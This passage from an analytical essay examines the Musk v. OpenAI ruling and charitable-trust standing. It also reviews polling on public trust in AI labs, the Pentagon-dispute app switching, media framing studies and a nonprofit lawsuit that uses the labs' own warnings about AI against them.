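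The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expected the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won that point, he would still have to prove that a trust existed and was breached.

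There is no sign of a ruling as of early December 2026. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, but in a separate trade-secret case, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Who can sue over a charity's purpose?

Musk's lawsuit got further than most people's could have. California lets the attorney general and people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue to enforce it. An influential summary of American trust law used to exclude donors from those who could sue, but its 2012 version includes people who created the trust. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer version.

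OpenAI objected that Musk had given much of his contribution through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose managers legally own the donations and take advice from the donor. The judge decided that Musk still had the right to sue. Neither an ordinary ChatGPT user nor someone who had donated to OpenAI for its general purposes would have had that right.

She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor set conditions for the post and sued when the university failed to appoint someone who met them. A court could compare the professor's qualifications with the conditions, and the alleged breach occurred when the university made the appointment.

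Musk could point to nothing that precise in OpenAI's founding documents. OpenAI had promised only to "seek to" open-source technology, so it could publish a little less each year without clearly breaking its promise. Its certificate of incorporation also ruled out organising OpenAI for anyone's private gain, but a nonprofit may own a business that makes its investors rich.

This vagueness also made it hard to know when to sue. In March 2019 the nonprofit was still in charge, and Altman told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit". If Musk had sued then, OpenAI could have answered that it was still pursuing its mission and had merely found a way to pay for it. By 2023 the change was much more obvious, but the jury decided he should have acted on the earlier signs. Anyone trying to enforce a vague promise risks suing before the breach is clear or after the time limit has passed.

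Murray and Andhov concluded from the case that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Musk was an awkward defender of OpenAI's mission because he owned a competitor that had given up its own public benefit status in 2024. The attorneys general did not have that conflict of interest, and the specific terms they obtained in 2025 should be easier to enforce than anything the founders wrote in 2015.

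## Did public trust follow the labs' words?

On 6 May 2026, in the second week of the Musk trial, the polling company Morning Consult gave 1,048 American adults a list of statements about US AI companies and asked which they agreed with. A few of the statements resemble the labs' missions. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that 15% thought the companies were "helping to solve important societal problems" and 13% thought they were "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". About twice as many, 31%, agreed that they "prioritize profit over the public good".

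These are poor results for companies that promise to benefit humanity and act responsibly. People may have noticed the labs breaking their promises, or they may distrust powerful companies whatever they say. Or most people may not know what the labs promised.

### Trust in the industry

The largest survey came from one of the labs, Anthropic (2026), which had the pollster YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. When YouGov asked what would ensure that AI serves humanity's interests, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three answers and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth.

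Morning Consult asked a different question, about which institutions people trusted to use AI responsibly, and its respondents rated AI companies above the federal government. The share who trusted AI companies was 14 points lower than the share who didn't. The gap was 18 points for large technology companies and 28 for the federal government. Both results could be right, because someone may want officials to make the rules for AI without trusting them to use it.

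Americans have also become warier of the technology itself. The share who told Morning Consult they did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. In a poll for the Economist on 13–16 February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% trusted AI not much or not at all. Bentley University and Gallup found that attitudes worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a score of 42 out of 100 on an index of feelings about AI, from a survey of more than 7,300 adults that October. But people can distrust a chatbot's answers without having an opinion of the company that made it.

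### Trust in individual labs

Morning Consult also runs daily surveys about particular brands. It asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing" a lot, some, not much or not at all. People can also answer that they don't know or have no opinion. The table gives the US results for March and April 2026. Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who don't.

| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
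|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6 points |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| xAI | About 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had almost the same net trust, at 9 and 8 points. But nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic. Among those who did, 65% trusted it, compared with 58% of those with an opinion of OpenAI.

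Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in a ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies, which Axios (2026) publishes with the Harris Poll. The Harris Poll (2026) surveyed 18,523 people, but they could rate only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with. Anthropic's score therefore comes from the minority who knew it, while a much larger share of Americans could rate OpenAI. The survey ran from 13 February to 3 March, so some people answered it just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

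ChatGPT had a net trust of 18 points in the US, twice OpenAI's. Many people evidently judge the product without thinking much about its maker, let alone the maker's mission.

### After the restructuring, the Pentagon dispute and the trial

Morning Consult's average net trust score for ten AI brands rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. That period includes both OpenAI's restructuring and the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, so the timing of the fall fits the idea that people noticed and disapproved.

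However, the average includes brands such as Microsoft Copilot and Apple Intelligence, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's legal form. Laughlin points to other bad news from late 2025, including layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental health incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. OpenAI's own net trust fell by only 2.2 points in the year to April, while Perplexity, an AI search company that was not accused of betraying a charity, lost 5.4 points.

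Trust in ChatGPT also rose that year in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives a change, including Germany, France and the UK, and fell only in the US, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's restructuring applied to users in all 15 countries, though people outside the US may have heard less about it.

American opinion split by party. Among Democrats, net trust in the ten brands fell from more than 12 points in October to 7.4 in April, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. A split in opinion fits Eisenberg's theory of vague goals, but President Trump's support for the industry explains a split by party more simply. Axios also found widening gaps between the parties' views of Nvidia and TikTok.

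Consumers reacted much more visibly to the Pentagon dispute. Just after Anthropic refused the military's terms at the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. US downloads of Claude grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when it became the top app in Apple's US store. On Monday, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

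*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a user boycott of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who thought it "applaudable" that a company had stood up to the government for "what it felt were its ethics".

This is the best evidence that the public rewards a lab for keeping to its stated limits, but the percentages make the effect look larger than it was. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday, but some of that was probably the normal weekend drop, since people use it for work and school. Compared with the previous week, it was down by only 2%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

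Other things may have contributed to Claude's rise that week. It had already been climbing Apple's App Store rankings for a month, from 124th place on 28 January. Anthropic had recently released a memory import feature, which may have made switching easier. Downloads of Gemini also grew faster than usual, although Google had no part in the dispute. Days of headlines must have introduced Claude to many people who had never heard of it, and some of them may have liked Anthropic for defying Trump rather than for its principles.

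Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy that same week, on 24 February. If the new users were following the labs' commitments closely, this should have put some of them off. Perhaps they knew about it and cared more about surveillance and weapons. I think it's more likely that most of them hadn't heard of the policy.

Many voters still had not heard of Anthropic after the dispute. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, surveyed 2,187 registered voters on 13–20 March, about two weeks later. Only 47% had heard of the company, and Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of it.

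None of these polls can show whether the Musk trial affected public trust. Morning Consult's series ends on 30 April, in the trial's first week, and the Harris Poll finished its survey almost two months earlier. Later polls would also reflect the reaction to the Hugging Face attack in July, which would be hard to separate from any loss of trust caused by the testimony about Altman's honesty.

### Warnings in the news

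News coverage could affect trust in the labs even among readers who know nothing about the labs' missions. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as someone giving a warning. Coverage increased tenfold after the launch, and journalists connected AI more closely with dangers and risks.

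In *The Many Morals of AI* (October 2026), Piper and Pearman compared news coverage of AI in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI published by 12 news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. Some morals urged caution, with themes such as risk, regulation and harm, while others celebrated innovation. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to contain a cautionary moral.

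Much of that difference seems to come from the general negativity of North American news. When Piper and Pearman took account of how negative each article was, the gap shrank to 5 points. They also analysed 4,000 non-AI articles and estimated that North American articles about AI were less likely to be negative (33.1%) than those about other subjects (40.8%).

Controlling for negativity may remove some real concern about AI, though, since an article about AI harming people is negative because of the harm. The articles also end a year before trust peaked in Morning Consult's series, so they can't explain why trust later fell.

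In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and tweets and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found a recurring debate about whether to speed up AI development or slow it down.

All three studies are about how people describe AI, and none measures how journalists cover a lab's mission. A study of such coverage would have to track phrases such as "benefits all of humanity" in the news and record whether reporters repeated, questioned or omitted them. Without such a study, the only evidence is individual stories, like those about OpenAI's launch.

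### Different expectations

People inside the labs may also find more meaning in a lab's mission than outsiders do. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of US adults mostly the same questions about the future of AI. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. In both groups, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment.

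Anthropic measured expectations rather than trust, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to work there. Still, the gap in expectations may help explain why arguments over missions matter so much inside the labs and so little outside. A lab's promise about humanity's future is urgent to someone who expects AI to match Nobel laureates within four years, but someone who expects a better search engine has more reason to care about jobs, misinformation and privacy, the worries that come up most often in polls.

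### A lawsuit built on the labs' own warnings

A few organisations have read the labs' public statements closely. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They accuse the companies of violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They also claim that the dangers of AI have forced them to divert resources from other work.

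Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and then uses the defendants' own warnings about AI against them. The plaintiffs agree with those warnings ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong"). They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Amodei's estimate of the risk and the warning about insurance in Anthropic's prospectus.

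The warnings are more useful to the plaintiffs than the missions would be. OpenAI can answer that it is still working to benefit humanity, but it's harder for a company to explain why it kept building something its chief executive had called a threat to everyone. Labs issued such warnings partly to show that they took safety seriously. If courts treat the warnings as admissions, company lawyers will presumably advise executives to say less, and the public will know less about what the labs fear.

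Promising to slow down also carries legal risks. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered a September antitrust case whose plaintiffs claimed that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) called the case a landmark on the day it was filed, which is early to make that judgement. The suit is also poor evidence of public opinion, because the four advocacy groups behind it are not typical readers of the labs' statements. In Morning Consult's May survey, only 20% of Americans agreed that there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation.

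### Why people distrust the labs

In August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". But he thought public distrust came from decades of scepticism towards corporations, and that AI was "just the latest iteration of it". In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Constantin (2026) called this explanation "harder to test".

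Amodei's remedy was to deliver real breakthroughs, such as "actually curing cancer". An OpenAI employee replied that the pharmaceutical industry delivers advances all the time and is still among the least trusted. She expected people to judge AI companies on pricing, lobbying and who ends up with the power, as well as on results. Morning Consult's data support her point about pharmaceuticals. Prescription medicines are the eighth most distrusted of the 198 kinds of product and service it tracks, and AI is the tenth.

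General distrust fits the surveys about the industry fairly well, but it doesn't explain the differences between brands. Gemini had the highest net trust in the table and the only large gain, even though it belongs to Google, one of the most powerful companies in the world. That gain also counts against the idea that people punish broken promises, because it came in a year that began two months after Google dropped its ban on weapons work.

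Some people do notice broken promises. So8res (2026) argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a lab that takes on building superintelligence also takes on a greater responsibility to change the dangerous circumstances it complains about. The employees who resigned, the nonprofits that sued and some of the people who deleted ChatGPT were also holding labs to their words. They can cause a lab a lot of trouble, but they are too few to change national poll results much.

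For individual labs, the data favour the simplest explanation, that most people don't know the missions and so can hardly be disappointed in them. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked Americans in May whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, and most didn't know enough to tell them apart. In the March survey of registered voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI but only 15% had heard of xAI. Recognition of the companies' chatbots was higher in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, in which 90% had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of xAI's Grok.

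This evidence is still indirect, because the polls asked about companies or products and not about what people thought a lab's mission was. Morning Consult surveys people every day, so its monthly figures for OpenAI alone, from before and after the October 2025 restructuring, would show whether the change did any damage that doesn't appear in the industry average. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could show one group the mission from OpenAI's tax return for 2023, show another the shorter one for 2024, and tell a third about the change, then ask all three how much they trust the company.
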